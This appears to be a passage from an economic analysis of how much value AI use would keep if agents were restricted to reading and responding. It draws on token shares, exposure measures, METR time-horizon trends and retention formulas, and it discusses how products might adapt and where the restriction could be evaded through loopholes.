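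AI use has so far grown more slowly at firms near the middle of OpenAI's enterprise customers than at OpenAI itself. OpenAI reports that these firms' token use grew 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold over a year, depending on the industry. Among OpenAI's own staff, the median worker's output tokens grew at least tenfold in every department in just over seven months. Each week, 95% of active users at OpenAI use plugins, which connect agents to company data and tools, compared with 9% at the middle firms.

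The gap may still close slowly. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with electric motors, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept everything else the same. The larger gains came decades later, when owners put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory floor. Johnston and colleagues think it is cheaper to reorganise digital work than a factory, so the delay may be shorter for agents.

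Even an accurate forecast of the token share would be a poor forecast of the need for actions, because staff who keep an agent open all day also ask it the questions they used to ask a chatbot. A lawyer who asks Codex to explain a clause adds to its token share without needing it to act. At OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work, so the token share there no longer distinguishes use that requires actions from use that requires only answers at all.

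OpenAI also has some evidence about value. Its *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, six researchers with agents do as much as ten without, so losing the agents would reduce a team's output by 40%.

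The same team would lose less if the AI could only read and respond, because it could still write code for people to install. Although the answers are also hypothetical, they suggest that the loss among some of the world's heaviest users would be large but not close to total.

### What AI could do in each occupation

Researchers also estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or already does. If use catches up with what is possible, exposure roughly indicates the eventual level of use. Anthropic compares four versions of this measure.

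| Measure | Tasks it counts |
|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure | Those that a language model could in theory speed up |
| Observed exposure | Those that people already do with Claude |
| Reported exposure | Those that workers think AI could do entirely on its own today |
| Anticipated exposure | Those that the same workers think it could do on its own in 12 months |

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* and found that it was only a fraction of what is theoretically feasible. Anthropic defines a job's observed exposure as higher if people use Claude for its tasks at work and if more of that use is automated or goes through the API.

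The workers' own estimates come from a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to usage data for about 9,700 respondents. Their estimates of what AI could already do were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic reports that nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks within 12 months, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them.

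These respondents differ from typical workers. Anthropic sampled Claude users and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the linked period. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Respondents also expected about the same increase whatever their occupation, so their answers may reflect a general belief about AI more than knowledge of their own tasks.

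Forecasting actions from exposure requires assuming that people will use AI for whatever it can do and that a known fraction of those tasks needs actions. Neither assumption is safe. Massenkoff and McCrory's gap between feasible and actual use is evidence against the first, at least in the short run. The four measures don't support the second, because none of them distinguishes tasks that need only an answer, such as a translation, from tasks that need an action, such as a bank transfer.

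Closing the gap could raise the share a great deal if the tasks people have not yet given to AI mostly need actions. Suppose the manager of the online shop spends 40% of the week on writing and questions, 30% on orders and payments, and 30% packing boxes. At first AI helps only with the writing and questions, so none of its work needs actions. If it later handles orders and payments too, it covers 70% of the week, and 43% of that work (30 out of 70) needs actions. If the new tasks are mostly analysis and reports instead, the share may hardly rise.

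### Longer task lengths

Forecasts of AI ability often use a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this measure for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would bring them up to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

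The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the measured times humans take on the tasks could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Past forecasts based on the trend have a mixed record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had by then added harder tasks.

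Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

The difference is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This puts their horizon at perhaps two or three hours, or about a tenth of METR's. Naam acknowledges that an expert may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its standard, which could explain a tenfold gap. OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly on real work. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13%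 to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A longer horizon also doesn't show what kind of work the agent is doing, which is a bigger problem for forecasting actions. An agent could spend 27 hours writing and testing a program in a sealed workspace and then hand it over as a single output. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which is mostly reading, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them, which is an action. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

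Weak judgment by AI would also keep people involved. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If a person has to review each stage of a job anyway, having that person carry out the next step as well adds less work. If AI's judgment improved, that review would no longer be needed, and requiring a person to carry out the steps would add more work.

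### A projection in tokens

None of these methods gives the surviving share directly, but tokens allow a simple projection. Let *g* be the agentic share of tokens and *r* the average retention of agentic use. If every token is worth the same and chat keeps all of its value, then:

surviving share = (1 − *g*) + *g* × *r*

Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, *g* was 64% in June 2026, so the surviving share was 0.36 + 0.64 × *r*, where *r* is retention. That is 55% if *r* is 0.3 and 74% if *r* is 0.6. If *g* rises to 90%, those shares fall to 37% and 64%.

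These results overstate the loss because they treat all agentic use as dependent on actions. If 27% of agentic tokens keep their full value, in line with the share of Claude Code sessions for exploring, planning, analysis or prose, only the remaining 73% lose anything. With *d* for that fraction, the formula becomes:

surviving share = 1 − *g* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

| Agentic share of tokens | Agentic use that needs actions | Surviving share if retention is 0.3 | Surviving share if retention is 0.6 |
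|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | 55% | 74% |
| 64% | 73% | 67% | 81% |
| 90% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| 90% | 73% | 54% | 74% |

Even the adjusted figures may be too low, because a longer job raises *g* even if the job is worth no more than before. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that the 64% partly reflects how much output Codex tasks produce.

The table also shows that retention affects the surviving share more than the agentic share does, though there is far less evidence about retention. In the unadjusted version, at a retention of 0.6, raising the agentic share from 64% to 90% lowers the surviving share by 10 points. Keeping the agentic share at 64% and halving retention to 0.3 lowers it by 19 points.

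### Retention as jobs get longer

Retention may fall as agents take on longer jobs, mainly because people run out of time for the manual steps. Suppose a job is worth 480 minutes of a manager's time and includes 100 steps that the AI may not take. At 2 minutes each, the steps take the manager 200 minutes. An unrestricted agent would need 20 minutes of instructions and review. Retention is then (480 − 200) ÷ (480 − 20), or 61%.

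Suppose the manager has five such jobs and an eight-hour day. With agents, the five jobs take a total of 100 minutes of the manager's time, for a gain of 2,300. By hand, the manager can finish only two, for a gain of 560, so retention falls to 24%.

In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point, while 67.4% of Codex users at other organisations never ran two at once. If those organisations start working the way OpenAI does, a restriction will affect them more even if each job stays the same.

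Retention falls with length only when the actions are spread through the job, though. If the AI can do the whole eight-hour job in a sealed workspace and return one finished file, the manager might spend 4 minutes installing it on top of the 20 minutes of review, and retention would be 99%.

### How people and products would adapt

All of these projections assume that behaviour stays the same. Under a restriction, software companies would redesign their products and customers would change how they work, so the loss could shrink over time.

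Ordinary software could act on AI outputs that a person has approved. The 150 refunds retained only 19% of their value when the manager had to enter them by hand. But the AI could return them as a list for the manager to read and approve, and a simple payment program could then pay each approved refund. If the manager's review takes 20 minutes, retention rises to 97%, although the AI still takes no action.

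Some products already use part of this design. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's dots can pay for purchases through a service called ChatGPT Wallet, and that the user confirms every payment. A dot also signs in to websites and browses them on its own cloud computer, so it does much more than read and respond. Under a restriction, a shop could let the AI fill a basket but take the order through its normal checkout.

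Better interfaces could also make manual steps faster. In the earlier checkout example, 24 rounds of pasting and testing took 2 minutes each, which reduced retention to 22%. If a button let the manager apply and test each change in half a minute, the 24 rounds would take 12 minutes and retention would be 87%.

A restriction might lead to new uses for answers. If agents generate 64% of an AI company's tokens and half of that use disappears, about a third of the company's output capacity becomes free. The company could use it to sell longer research or cheaper advice. But answers would probably become cheaper without a restriction too, so only the uses that the spare capacity adds should count toward offsetting the loss.

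Some evidence suggests that people adapt slowly. Johnston and colleagues describe a field experiment by Dillon and co-authors (2025) in which workers received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that the number or mix of their tasks changed. People who lost their agents might be just as slow to reorganise their work.

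Redesign would also help some tasks more than others. Payments and orders are easy to list because a person can understand each item and one item rarely depends on another. Repairs to a live system are harder to list because the result of one change determines the next.

### Running a model's output automatically

The easiest adaptation would be to let ordinary software carry out whatever the model returns, without approval. This would restore nearly all the lost value, but it would also defeat the restriction, as with the shop's automatically sent drafts.

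Between approving every item and approving nothing, there are several arrangements that a company might try to defend. For the shop's refunds, they could look like this:

| Arrangement | Does a person decide on each refund? | Does it respect the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reads every row, then approves the list | Yes | Yes |
| The manager checks only the total, then approves the list | Not really | In form only |
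| Software pays any refund under £20 that the model lists | No | No |
| Software refunds any item that the model labels "faulty" | No | No |

The last row is the least obvious, because the model gives only a one-word answer. But that word triggers the payment automatically, so in effect the model issues the refund. The manager wrote the rule but didn't decide that this particular kettle was faulty.

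Applied strictly, this test would forbid some ordinary uses of AI, such as software that moves an email into a folder according to a model's label. Regulators would probably want to exempt steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. That would preserve much of the value of automatic sorting but create a loophole, because a company could build a large job out of many small exempt steps. For example, twenty refunds of £19 might each be exempt but would together cost a shop £380.
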